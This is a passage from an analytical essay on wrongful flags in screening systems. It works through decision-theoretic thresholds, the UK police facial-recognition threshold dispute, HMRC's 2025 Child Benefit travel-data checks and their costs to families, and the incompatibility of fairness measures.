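The European passenger scheme is closer to the case critics have in mind. Wernick, Medlar and colleagues (2025) make the rarity argument against it in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*. At an assumed accuracy of 99.9%, they expect 500,000 wrongful flags a year within the EU, which implies about 500 million passengers. They add that removing bias would not remove these errors, and that neither the directive nor the Court of Justice addressed the problem.

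The 500,000 is an illustration, since no published figure gives the scheme's real accuracy. The error rate reported in 2022, five wrong identifications in every six flags, is bad but far better than a search only for terrorists could achieve. If both figures described the same system, it would also flag 100,000 people correctly every year, or one passenger in 5,000. Terrorists could be only a tiny part of that group, so most would have to be other serious criminals or people the police already want. Wernick and colleagues note, following earlier legal scholars, that the Court never defined a correct flag, so the five-in-six rate is hard to interpret.

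Staff review each hit, so how much a wrongful flag harms a passenger depends on whether the reviewers catch the mistake. If they do, the passenger is not stopped and will normally never know, although officials have looked at their data, perhaps including police records. If staff wrongly pass the hit on, the passenger may face questions at the airport and, in a bad case, miss a flight.

The follow-up check works well when a booking matches a wanted person's name, because a date of birth or a passport number can settle the matter in a minute and is largely independent of whatever caused the mix-up. It works poorly when a booking matches preset criteria, because no document proves that the passenger is not a smuggler. Wernick and colleagues asked survey respondents about patterns such as late booking, payment in cash, an odd route and no luggage. A reviewer who sees the same odd booking as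 the computer has the same reason for suspicion. To learn more, the reviewer has to search other records or question the traveller, which causes some of the harm the check is supposed to prevent. Outsiders also cannot find out how well the reviewers do, because member states do not have to report false positives. Wernick and colleagues therefore say that the Court's safeguards rest on a "legal fiction".

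The same researchers tried to measure how many wrongful flags people find acceptable. In April 2023 they surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland, chosen to represent the population. Each respondent read a scenario in which a computer had flagged some of 200 passengers, and officers had then examined those people and sorted them into criminals and false alarms. The researchers varied the number of false alarms from 1 to 30 and the number of criminals from 0 to 4. Respondents then chose between finding criminals, even if that meant more false alarms, and protecting innocent passengers' privacy, even if that meant fewer alerts. From these choices, the researchers estimated that people would switch from finding criminals to protecting privacy at about 26 false alarms per 200 air passengers (13%) and 22 per 200 ferry passengers (11%).

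A rate of 13% across 500 million passengers would mean 65 million wrongful flags a year, 130 times the number that Wernick and colleagues worry about. This is not good evidence of public consent. The estimate for flights is near the top of the range that respondents saw, so it depends on the statistical model. The number of criminals caught made no detectable difference, which suggests that people were not weighing false alarms against results. The scenario also assumed that officers cleared every innocent person, so respondents were judging errors that would be corrected. Wernick and colleagues point to Finns' high trust in the authorities and to the difficulty of weighing harms that happen to other people. Only about 2% of respondents said they belonged to an ethnic group that faces discrimination in Finland.

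### The conditions

A follow-up check can be added to the comparison of wrongful and correct flags. Let a be the share of wrongly flagged people whom the check fails to clear, and b the share of correctly flagged people whom it keeps. Innocent people are then the majority of those who suffer the consequences when

(1 − π)qa > πsb

Without a follow-up check, a system with 90% sensitivity and a false positive rate of 0.1% flags more innocent people than real cases once the target is rarer than about 1 in 900. If a check clears 90% of the innocent and keeps 90% of the real cases, the target must be rarer than about 1 in 8,100 for the innocent to be the majority. If the check draws on the same bad data and clears only half of the innocent, the threshold is about 1 in 1,600. These thresholds are based only on the number of people affected, but harm also depends on what happens to each person.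 Ten people whom the police stop for a few minutes at most do not bear most of the burden of a system that leads to 962 arrests.

The argument from rarity is strongest against systems that predict rare conduct from weak evidence and act on the prediction immediately. Polygraph screening for spies meets the conditions on rarity, error rate and follow-up, and the harm depends on what the employer does with a failed test. Flagging airline passengers by their booking patterns probably meets them too, for passengers whom reviewers wrongly refer for further action. Michigan's MiDAS, which used fixed rules, completely met the conditions on harm and follow-up, because its flags were themselves findings of fraud and nobody reviewed them for almost two years. Matching faces against a short list of people likely to be nearby fails the condition on the false positive rate by a wide margin, so its opponents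 do better to argue about privacy, cost and who goes on the list.

Even when all the conditions are met, the argument does not settle whether an operator should screen. A single miss in airport security can kill hundreds of people, so a government may decide that preventing one justifies many brief, polite wrongful stops. The argument shows who bears the burden of that decision, and it gives the operator a reason to limit the harm each wrongful flag does to the person flagged.

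## Who sets the threshold and which costs are counted

Whoever sets a threshold decides how many wrongful flags are worth accepting to avoid one more miss. That decision gives each type of error a weight, even if nobody writes the weights down. Decision theory has a simple rule for turning the weights into a threshold, and the result depends heavily on whose costs the operator includes.

### The expected-cost rule

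Let p be the probability that a particular person is what the operator is looking for, C1 the cost of a wrongful flag and C2 the cost of a miss. If the operator flags the person, the flag is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost (the average over many such people) is (1 − p)C1. If the operator lets the person go, the expected cost is pC2. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − p)C1 is less than pC2, which rearranges to

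p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

Suppose a benefit agency loses £1,000 for every fraud it misses and spends £20 of staff time on every wrongful flag. It breaks even on flagging a claimant whose probability of fraud is 20/1,020, or about 2%, so it sets its threshold there. Among claimants at that threshold, it flags 50 honest people for each fraudster.

If a wrongful flag also costs the claimant £480 in lost pay, phone calls and late rent, C1 becomes £500 and the threshold rises to 500/1,500, or 33%. At that threshold there are two honest claimants for each fraudster. The £480 is an uncounted cost, meaning a cost of the screening that the operator neither pays nor counts. Economists call such costs externalities.

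The two thresholds lead to opposite decisions about everyone whose probability of fraud lies between 2% and 33%. Take 1,000 claimants who each have a 10% chance of being fraudsters. If the agency flags them all, it saves £100,000 on the 100 frauds and spends £18,000 on the 900 wrongful flags, a gain of £82,000. The 900 honest claimants lose £432,000, so the overall loss is £350,000, but the agency's accounts record only its own £82,000 gain.

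A low threshold also makes weak tools look worthwhile. If 1% of claimants are fraudsters, a flag needs a likelihood ratio of only about 2 to reach the 2% threshold, but nearly 50 to reach 33%. A tool with a ratio of 4 would be good enough if an agency counted only its own costs, but far too weak if it counted everyone's.

The rule works only if the score is a true probability, so recalibration matters even though it can't make a tool better at telling cases from non-cases. C2 is the difference in cost between missing a case and catching it, so if the agency recovers only half of what it is owed, C2 falls to £500 and the thresholds rise to about 4% and 50%. Adding up costs in pounds also treats £480 from a claimant's rent money as no worse than £480 from the Treasury. An operator that gave the claimant's pounds double weight would set its threshold at 49%.

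### Misses have victims too

The people harmed when screening misses a case often find it as hard to object as the people it wrongly flags. Taxpayers cover undetected benefit fraud, and an offender whom the police fail to identify may harm someone else. The British government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* includes the case of Phillip Thompson, who admitted burgling 79 properties after police identified him by searching stored photographs. The Metropolitan Police's *Retrospective facial recognition equality impact assessment* describes how the same kind of search gave detectives early leads on a murder at the 2024 Notting Hill Carnival. They corroborated the leads by other means, and courts later convicted the suspects.

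If a miss means another burglary or another killing, C2 is far above £1,000, and the right threshold can be very low even after counting every cost to innocent people. C1 may also be small, because a possible match that a trained officer rejects after a minute costs the person in the photograph almost nothing.

Operators can also leave out the costs to victims. A police force does not pay for the goods a burglar steals, and a social media company that misses a threat pays nothing to the person threatened. An operator that ignored those losses would set its threshold too high. Benefit agencies differ because missed fraud comes out of their own budgets, so their accounts include the full cost of misses but only a small part of the cost of wrongful flags.

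Some scholars argue on similar grounds that making risk tools treat racial groups more equally must reduce public safety somewhat, because courts would release more people who go on to offend. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reject this using Florida records from the COMPAS risk tool. They found that models of this type worsen the racial bias already in the data, and that correcting it need not make predictions of reoffending less accurate. Part of their reasoning is that the records show arrests rather than crimes, so some of the supposed misses are products of biased policing. This is a good reason to distrust the C2 in a forecast of rearrest. It applies much less to face matching, which has a definite right answer, so a lost match is a real loss.

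### Blackstone, *Mathews* and the return on investment

Courts and governments weighed these errors long before computers. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the expected-cost rule gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 91%. The ten-to-one ratio should not be used as a target for the number of errors, because an operator could meet it by missing more guilty people.

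| Weighing | Wrongful flag : miss | Flag above | Wrongful flags accepted per correct one at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's own costs | £20 : £1,000 | 2% | 50 |
| Agency's and claimant's costs | £500 : £1,000 | 33% | 2 |
| Equal weight, as in most civil lawsuits | 1 : 1 | 50% | 1 |
| Blackstone's ratio | 10 : 1 | 91% | 0.1 |

Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio was about convictions, which are much more serious than a flag that only prompts someone to look at a file. The ratio does fit systems whose flags are themselves findings of guilt. Michigan's MiDAS, which worked by fixed rules, issued fraud findings that were correct 7% of the time, while the ratio implies a minimum of 91%.

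The US Supreme Court took a different approach in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without a prior hearing, and the Court had to decide whether the Constitution entitled him to one. It weighed three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk that the existing procedure would wrongly take it away, together with the probable value of extra safeguards; and the government's interest, including the expense of those safeguards. Roughly, an agency owes people a safeguard if the harm it prevents is greater than the burden it creates.

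Suppose the benefit agency could phone each of the 1,000 flagged claimants before stopping any payments, at £15 a call, and this would spare 60% of the honest ones their £480 loss. Each call would prevent £259 of harm on average (0.9 × 0.6 × £480), so the calls would easily pass the *Mathews* test. They would also lower the break-even threshold from 33% to under 20%, because a wrongful flag would do less damage. The *Mathews* test applies to the procedure around a flag, while Blackstone's ratio applies to how sure the operator must be.

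The flagged person's loss is the first factor in the *Mathews* test, but judges have to estimate it. The majority ruled against Eldridge because it thought a disabled worker was likely to be less needy than someone on welfare, and noted that he could recover back payments if he won later. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that the lender had foreclosed on the Eldridges' home and creditors had repossessed their furniture, leaving the family to sleep in one bed.

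Governments more often justify screening by its return on investment, the money recovered or saved for each pound the operator spends. HMRC, the UK tax authority, has estimated a return of 14 to 1. The agency with the 1,000 flagged claimants would report a return of more than 5 to 1, but including the claimants' losses would reduce it to 22p for each pound.

A high average return also encourages an operator to lower its threshold, since the next group of people down will still bring in more than they cost. On the agency's figures, this holds down to claimants with a 2% chance of fraud. The incentive is stronger if some honest people pay what the agency wrongly demands. If one wrongly flagged claimant in ten pays a £500 bill, the agency collects an average of £50 from each wrongful flag and spends £20 on it. Its C1 is then negative, and on its own accounts it would profit from flagging everybody.

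### One threshold for 19 million photographs

In 2024, British police forces had to choose between two thresholds for the face search on the Police National Database. An officer with a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a shop camera, can compare it with about 19 million photographs that police have taken of people in custody. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software. The officer has no prior reason to suspect anybody in the database, so each search screens everyone in it. AI software made by Cognitec scores how similar each photograph is to the suspect's picture, and the officer sees the ones that score above the threshold. A trained operator then compares the faces, and an investigating officer checks again.

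The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the government-commissioned study of this software, used pictures of 401 volunteers, most of them from agencies for actors and extras. It searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photographs, divided equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches where the volunteer was in the database.

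Another 3,914 searches used pictures of volunteers who were not in the database, so any match was false. At a threshold of 0.8, the share of these searches that returned a match varied greatly depending on who was in the picture.

| Person in the picture | Searches returning a false match at 0.8 |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |
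| Aged 21 to 29 | 5.2% |
| Aged 42 to 76 | 0.1% |

The volunteer in the picture represents the real offender, who loses nothing from a false match. A false match harms the stranger whose custody photograph comes up. When the volunteer is a young Black woman, that stranger probably is too, because the software confuses people who look alike.

At a threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches for any group and still found 91.9% of the people who were in the database. It missed Black volunteers most often, finding 87% of them, compared with 91% of white volunteers and 98% of Asian volunteers.

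At a score of 0.8, the software must have found between 87% and 100% of the Black volunteers, since it found 87% at the stricter setting. A match at 0.8 therefore had a likelihood ratio of 16 to 18 when the picture showed a Black person, and of more than 2,000 when it showed a white person. The second figure is based on almost no false matches and could be well off, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. The expected-cost rule uses probabilities, so applying the same score threshold to everyone sets a much looser standard of evidence against Black people in the database.

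### The raised threshold and its reversal

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey based on internal documents, reports that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold for matches, which greatly reduced the bias. The higher threshold also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that the system produced fewer investigative leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

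Some of the leads the forces complained of losing were pictures of the wrong people. If the higher threshold kept about 92% of the true matches, as 0.9 did in the laboratory, then at most 15 or so of every 100 searches contained a true match. About 40 of the 56 possible matches would then have been false, including most of the leads the forces lost. But real crime images are much worse than the volunteers' photographs, and a blurred picture of the right man can easily score below a strict threshold, so the police may also have lost many true matches.

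Nobody has published how many of the extra leads turned out to be right, which is the figure that would decide the question. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports that about 2% of Police Scotland's searches in 2023–24 gave a positive match or a lead. That is suggestive, but it covers one force with fairly few searches, and its picture quality and record-keeping may differ from those elsewhere.

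The police had a reasonable argument for the lower setting. Two people check each possible match, which should limit the harm from a false match, and by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. Wilding and Boffey add that nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match. Four leads of the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members oversee the forces, said in a joint statement that the absence of known harm was "more by luck than design" (APCC, 2025).

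Even on the police's argument, a single national setting is hard to defend. Missing a murderer is far worse than missing a shoplifter, so the expected-cost rule would allow a low threshold in a murder inquiry and require a higher one for petty theft. Newer software would also have made the threshold easier to choose. The database ran version 5.5 of the Cognitec program when version 5.9 was current, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The company says its upgrades since then have greatly reduced the bias.

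Neither the people in the database nor the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, had a say in any of this. The ICO learned of the bias only in late November 2025, more than a year after the police chiefs did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. The Home Office published the test results that December, but it and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. It must have been lower than 0.9, because the Home Office said the police setting returned over 99% of true matches, and 0.9 returned only 91.9% in the same tests.

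The police seem to have kept a low threshold since then. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a post by a company that sells face-comparison software, reports the findings of an official police inspection published in November 2026. Forces made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, an even higher share than before the 2024 change. The inspectors found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. They also found that some officers had relied on possible matches without enough further checks, which weakens the argument that a false match does little harm.

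The Home Office has bought replacement software from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested it on the same collection of volunteers' pictures and found settings at which its accuracy is high and does not differ significantly between groups. In December 2025 the Home Office planned to try it out early in 2026. By November 2026 the date for forces to begin adopting it had become "from next year" (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026), so the biased software will have stayed in use for more than two years after police chiefs learned of the bias.

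A better algorithm reduces the trade-off, but someone still has to choose the threshold. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia tests left later changes to the national settings for the police to consider "as a matter of operational policy". The council reversed the higher threshold in 2024 under the same arrangement. The government now plans an independent watchdog that could seek a court injunction against forces that break the rules. William Webster, who holds the existing oversight post, welcomed the plan in the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He also asked who would decide whether each use of the technology is effective and acceptable, a question the government had not yet answered when he wrote on 17 November.

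## What a wrongful flag costs the person flagged

The £480 that a wrongful flag cost claimants of the imaginary benefit agency was invented. Real operators seldom work out the actual cost, partly because some of the harm is hard to price. But a rough estimate is possible for a check that HMRC, the UK tax authority, ran on Child Benefit in 2025, based on the findings of auditors who later went through its records.

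### The kinds of cost

Lost income is the easiest cost to count, as when an agency stops a benefit or a platform closes an account that somebody earns a living from. If the money is later paid back, the flagged person has in effect given the operator an interest-free loan, which a family without savings may be unable to afford. For example, George Eldridge's family lost their home while he was without his benefits.

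People who are wrongly flagged also lose time reading letters, collecting documents and waiting on the phone. Some pay a lawyer, and when the fee is higher than the sum in dispute, it can be cheaper to pay a bill they don't owe. Distress and stigma often come together. Working Families (2025), a British charity, commented that a sudden stop to Child Benefit is worrying for any reason, and probably more distressing when it comes with an accusation of fraud. The gravest harm is loss of liberty, as when police arrest someone after a false face match.

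People may also avoid a service after a bad experience with it. A parent who gives up a valid claim loses money every week, and the agency can record that loss as a saving. Fear of being flagged may be enough to make people give up valid claims, even when nobody has made an error.

Researchers call the costs of dealing with the state "administrative burden". The scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan divide it into learning costs, such as finding out what a letter means; compliance costs, such as forms, documents and phone calls; and psychological costs, such as stress and stigma. Most claimants bear some of this burden when they apply, and a wrongful flag makes honest people bear it again. The usual measure is time. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, American agencies must estimate how many hours the public spends on each form. Multiplying the hours by a wage gives a cost in money but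 leaves out the psychological costs.

### How a flight booking stopped a payment

HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents can generally claim it only while they live in the UK, but HMRC may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. If the family moves abroad without reporting it, the payments can continue for years.

HMRC looked for these families by matching data under a fixed rule, without AI. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, describes the steps. HMRC sent claimants' names, dates of birth, addresses and National Insurance numbers to the Home Office, which compared them with airline records and returned the names of people who seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more. HMRC staff removed some cases, such as civil servants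 posted overseas, then suspended the remaining payments by hand and posted letters asking for proof of residence.

The airline records did not reliably show who had left. Airlines send passengers' details before departure, so the records include people who missed the flight or cancelled the trip. The records did not show who had come home by ferry or train. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came back through Dublin also appeared never to have returned. HMRC knew the records had limitations, and the Home Office had advised that they could not establish where anyone lived.

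In a 2024 pilot, HMRC added a check of Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the payroll system through which employers deduct tax, because someone still employed in the UK had probably not emigrated. The Home Office matched a random sample of 200,000 claimants, and HMRC investigated 4,183 of the matches. The payroll check cleared 527 people before HMRC had contacted them or affected their payments. HMRC opened enquiries into the other 3,656 and found 61% of them ineligible.

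### What HMRC changed before the rollout

HMRC expanded the checks in August 2025, after making two changes on purpose and another without noticing.

The most important change moved the payroll check from the start of an enquiry to the end, after the payments had stopped. HMRC had planned to use experienced staff from tax credits, an older benefit, but they were not available in time. It used temporary staff instead, and judged the payroll check too complicated for them to do at the start. Operational staff, analysts and policy staff agreed the change at a workshop in May 2025 without formally assessing the risk. In an early explanation, published in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit*, the government said the check had been "inadvertently omitted".

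HMRC also lengthened the letter it sent to people who had travelled to the European Economic Area, because it wanted more information to identify those who could still claim under the Brexit withdrawal agreement. The new form had 73 questions over 14 pages, up from 14 questions in the pilot, and 27 of them were about the claimant's partner. HMRC did not test the form or show it to its own customer service specialists. It believes that most claimants in the rollout received this form.

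The Home Office's matching had changed to cover absences over five years instead of 12 months, but HMRC discovered this only after the rollout had begun. The longer period brought in old bookings and even absences from before a child was born.

Two mothers described the effects of a wrongful flag in *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*, an article on the Northern Irish investigative news site The Detail. Sharna Vincent had booked a holiday in Portugal for October 2023, but serious illness kept her family at home. Two years later HMRC wrote that it was stopping her Child Benefit and might reclaim past payments, which she could not afford to repay. Jessica Paine's work trip to Mexico in March 2024 was postponed, and she never checked in for the flight. She sent HMRC her bank statements and medical records to prove that she had not emigrated, and resented having to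 do so.

Vincent said she had worked for the same company for 30 years, so a check of PAYE payroll records would probably have cleared her at once. It could not have cleared Paine, because PAYE does not cover self-employed people like her. Both bookings were more than 12 months old, so the pilot's shorter period would probably have left out both women.

### The results

By October, HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payments in every case. Calls from claimants rose from 132 in the week of 15 September to 3,205 in the week of 27 October, according to the National Audit Office. HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October and trained its new staff in a simplified payroll check. By mid-November it had used the check to restart 5,327 payments automatically. It also let people confirm by phone that they still lived in the UK, gave them four more weeks to reply, and apologised.

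The auditors compared the pilot with the rollout by counting every match that HMRC investigated, including people cleared by the payroll check.

| Outcome by April 2026 | Pilot | 2025 rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Ineligible | 54% | 38% |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 34% | 37% |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 13% | 22% |
| Still open | 0% | 3% |

59% of the people whose payments HMRC stopped in the rollout were eligible or had been cleared by the payroll check. Excluding the 5,327 payroll cases raises the share found ineligible from 38% to 49%, which is still below the pilot's 61%. So the missing check seems to explain about half of the fall in precision. The longer matching period probably explains some of the rest. HMRC attributes the gap to the phone calls, which let people confirm their eligibility without documents.

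If HMRC is right, some people who had moved abroad may have persuaded it to restore their benefit, and the 59% overstates the number of wrongful flags. But the figure may also leave out some wrongful flags, because HMRC ends the benefit of anyone who does not reply and counts them as ineligible. Not replying is good evidence that a family has left, but some families still in the UK may have missed the letter or given up on the form. In the pilot, claimants overturned about 14% of the ineligible findings on appeal, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*.

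### The official count of wrongly stopped families

HMRC first told Parliament's Treasury Committee that 3,673 families were eligible. A minister put the number at 14,994 as of the end of November, and in January John-Paul Marks, HMRC's chief executive, told the committee it had reached 17,048, or 71% of the total. In March he revised it down to about 13,700.

Most of the early rise came from HMRC closing more cases, and the fall came from correcting an error. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of the March letter, explains that HMRC had wrongly included cases it assessed but never opened. A later letter by Marks (2026) gives corrected figures for every month.

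| Counted to the end of | Eligible, as first reported | Eligible, corrected | Ineligible, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3,673 | 2,500 | 600 |
| November 2025 | 14,994 | 10,800 | 1,000 |
| December 2025 | 17,048 | 12,800 | 1,000 |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 13,700 | 9,600 |
| July 2026 (to the 27th) | 14,400 | 14,400 | 9,300 |

The table also shows why early results are misleading. At the end of November only 8% of closed cases were ineligible, but by July the share was 39%. Eligible parents wanted their money back and replied quickly, while people who had left the country often did not reply, so HMRC closed most of their cases in January and February. At the January hearing, the Treasury Committee's chair remarked that a 5% rate of ineligible claims was "a lot of pain to have gone through" (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Marks replied, correctly, that the rate would probably settle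 between 30% and 50%.

The count of eligible families has risen again since February, by about 700, partly because some people found ineligible have successfully challenged the decision. The National Audit Office's press release *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* refers to "over 8000" eligible claimants, which seems to leave out the 5,327 cleared by the payroll check, whose payments HMRC had also stopped.

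### The ledger

HMRC estimates that the 2025 rollout saved £60 million before running costs, or about £6,450 for each of the 9,300 ineligible claims. At 2026–27 rates, a family with the average 1.7 children receives about £39.50 a week, so £6,450 is roughly three years of benefit. The estimate must therefore include payments HMRC expects to avoid in future years, or past overpayments it hopes to recover.

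| Gains to the taxpayer | Costs to eligible families |
|---|---|
| £60 million of estimated gross savings | Payments suspended at once for about 14,400 families |
| About 9,300 ineligible claims ended | Letters of up to 14 pages, with over 70 questions |
| | Many of the 22,500 calls that HMRC handled |
| | £3,200 of compensation received, by 51 people in all |

The suspended payments can be estimated from the auditors' weekly figures and Marks's monthly ones. The average enquiry began in early October. If HMRC closed each month's cases mid-month and restarted payments immediately, eligible families waited about seven weeks on average. At £39.50 a week, that is about £280 per family, or £4 million in total. HMRC has backdated the payments, so the £4 million was only delayed. The wait varied widely, and about 1,600 of the eligible families were still unconfirmed at the end of December.

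The remaining costs require guesses, so the table below gives low, middle and high estimates for the 14,400 eligible families. Only the numbers of families come from official sources, and the hours are assumptions that no survey supports.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours spent by each of 5,327 families cleared by the payroll check | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Hours spent by each of the other 9,100 or so | 2 | 6 | 12 |
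| Value of an hour | £12.21 | £12.21 | £20 |
| Total value of time | £0.3m | £0.8m | £2.6m |
| Interest and late charges | None | £5 each, £0.1m | £200 for one family in ten, £0.3m |
| Distress | None | £63 each, £0.9m | £300 each, £4.3m |
| Total | £0.3m | £1.8m | £7.2m |

The £12.21 was the minimum hourly wage for adults over 20 in 2025. The £5 is roughly the interest a family would pay if it put the missing payments on a credit card charging 25% a year. The £63 is the average compensation HMRC paid the 51 people, and the middle estimate assumes every eligible family deserved that much.

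The eligible families' unpaid costs average about £120 each on the middle estimate and £500 on the high one. Even the high total is only 12% of the £60 million saved. The average eligible family would have had to lose about £4,200 for the costs to cancel out the savings. The expected-cost rule gives a similar answer. Missing someone ineligible costs £6,450, so before counting HMRC's staff costs, flagging a person is worthwhile if the chance that they are ineligible is above about 2% on the middle estimate, or 7% on the high one. In the rollout that chance was 39%.

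Opening these enquiries made sense even with the families' costs included, but HMRC could have collected nearly all the same money with much less harm by running the payroll check at the start. On the middle assumptions, the 5,327 families cleared by that check bore about £0.5 million of avoidable cost. Running it at the start would have been worth up to about £20 per case, and looking up a payroll record probably costs less than that.

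HMRC also gained little by suspending payments instantly. A month's notice would have cost about £1.6 million in extra payments to the 9,300 ineligible claimants, less than 3% of the estimated savings. HMRC could have asked for that money back, though recovering it from people abroad may be difficult.

The average cost of a wrongful flag can hide the worst cases. Seven weeks without Child Benefit is a nuisance to a couple with two salaries but may cause a single parent to miss rent, and one eviction does more harm than hundreds of hours of paperwork. The MP Andrew Snowden warned of debt and reliance on food banks, but nobody has measured how often either happened. HMRC could not tell the auditors how long it took on average to restart a payment.

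HMRC pointed out to the auditors that complaints and compensation had remained low. Most families may have suffered little, but a claimant has to ask for compensation and show financial loss or distress, and a parent who has just answered 73 questions may not want to write to HMRC again for £63. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee surveyed people who had used other government compensation schemes, many of them for far graver harm, and 76% said they had found claiming distressing or retraumatising (*System failure in govt compensation schemes*, 2026). In the child benefit case, the £3,200 covers less than 0.2% of the middle estimate of the families' costs.

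### HMRC's case and the relaunch

HMRC estimates that fraud and error cost Child Benefit £270 million a year, or 2% of spending, mostly because claimants had not reported a change in their circumstances. Moving abroad is one common change. HMRC originally estimated that unreported moves cost £10 million to £30 million a year, a figure it calls conservative.

HMRC also compared the checks with asking every family to reconfirm its claim from time to time. If reconfirming took each of the 6.9 million families 15 minutes, they would spend 1.7 million hours in total, while the middle estimate for the 2025 rollout of the checks is about 65,000 hours. Asking everyone would take less of families' time only if each could finish in about half a minute. Reconfirmation would also catch other errors, such as teenagers who had left school, but parents who overlooked the request could lose money they were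 entitled to.

The comparison supports checking a small group, but not the way HMRC treated that group. Before the rollout, HMRC expected eligible claimants to face a "small additional administrational burden". HMRC was right that less than 1% of recipients would be affected, but the burden grew when it lengthened the form and moved the payroll check. Spreading the work over everyone would take each family minutes, while targeting leaves a few thousand families with hours of work and a gap in their income.

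HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026 with a different process. Staff check payroll records before contacting anyone, and claimants have a month to reply before HMRC suspends a payment. If they do not reply, they have another month after the suspension before HMRC decides whether to end the claim. The initial form has 15 questions, and HMRC no longer asks for letters from schools or doctors. The matching now includes ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys, and HMRC excludes cases where the child was born after the absence. HMRC began with only 50 new enquiries a week, and a separate team checked every case.

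By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, finding the claimant ineligible in almost half of the closed cases. That share may rise as more cases close, because people who have left the country tend not to reply. Marks expects the five-year savings to fall short of the £350 million first forecast. HMRC is considering a longer matching period again to limit the shortfall, this time with safeguards against flagging absences that ended before the claim began.

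Most official criticism has been of the rollout rather than the idea. The chair of the Treasury Committee called HMRC's approach "cavalier" (Dunton, 2025, *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*). The chair of the Public Accounts Committee praised the pilot but called the rollout poorly managed (Civil Service World, 2026, *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*). That committee opened its own inquiry and took written evidence until 3 July 2026 on how government should manage the risks of trying new methods against fraud.

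The costs fell unevenly across the UK. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants in Northern Ireland and found 744 of them eligible, so 90% of those flags were wrong, compared with about 61% overall. The pilot had included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland, which HMRC officials think may have been too few to reveal the problem with Dublin airport. HMRC now excludes Northern Ireland claimants who travel to Ireland from the checks. In April 2026 it resumed checks on those who travel elsewhere, after finding that they were ineligible about as often as claimants in the rest of the UK.

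## Why wrongful flags fall more on some groups

HMRC's flags were wrong more often in Northern Ireland than in the UK as a whole. This comparison uses precision, the share of flags that are correct, which is only one measure of whether a system treats groups equally. Other measures can lead to the opposite conclusion about the same system, and in many arguments over biased screening each side cites a correct figure for a different measure.

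### Three meanings of equal treatment

Equal treatment can mean equal false positive rates, so that the system is as likely to flag an innocent person in one group as in another. It can also mean equal sensitivity, so that the system finds the same share of real cases in each group, or equal precision, so that a flag is as likely to be correct in one group as in another.

All three sound reasonable, but Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that no useful system can satisfy them all when the groups have different base rates, unless its flags are never wrong. The proof takes a few lines of arithmetic. Keep π for a group's base rate and s for sensitivity, and write P for precision. Correct flags amount to πs of the group. At precision P there are (1 − P)/P wrongful flags for every correct one, so wrongful flags amount to πs(1 − P)/P of the group. Dividing by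 the innocent share, 1 − π, gives:

false positive rate = π/(1 − π) × (1 − P)/P × s

If screening has the same precision and sensitivity in two groups but prevalence differs, the false positive rates must differ too. Suppose an operator screens 10,000 people from each group, with 50% precision and 60% sensitivity in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 20% |
| Rule-breakers | 1,000 | 2,000 |
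| Correct flags | 600 | 1,200 |
| Wrongful flags | 600 | 1,200 |
| Innocent people | 9,000 | 8,000 |
| False positive rate | 6.7% | 15% |

The system is more than twice as likely to flag an innocent person in group B, even though its flags are equally reliable in both groups and it finds the same share of rule-breakers in each.

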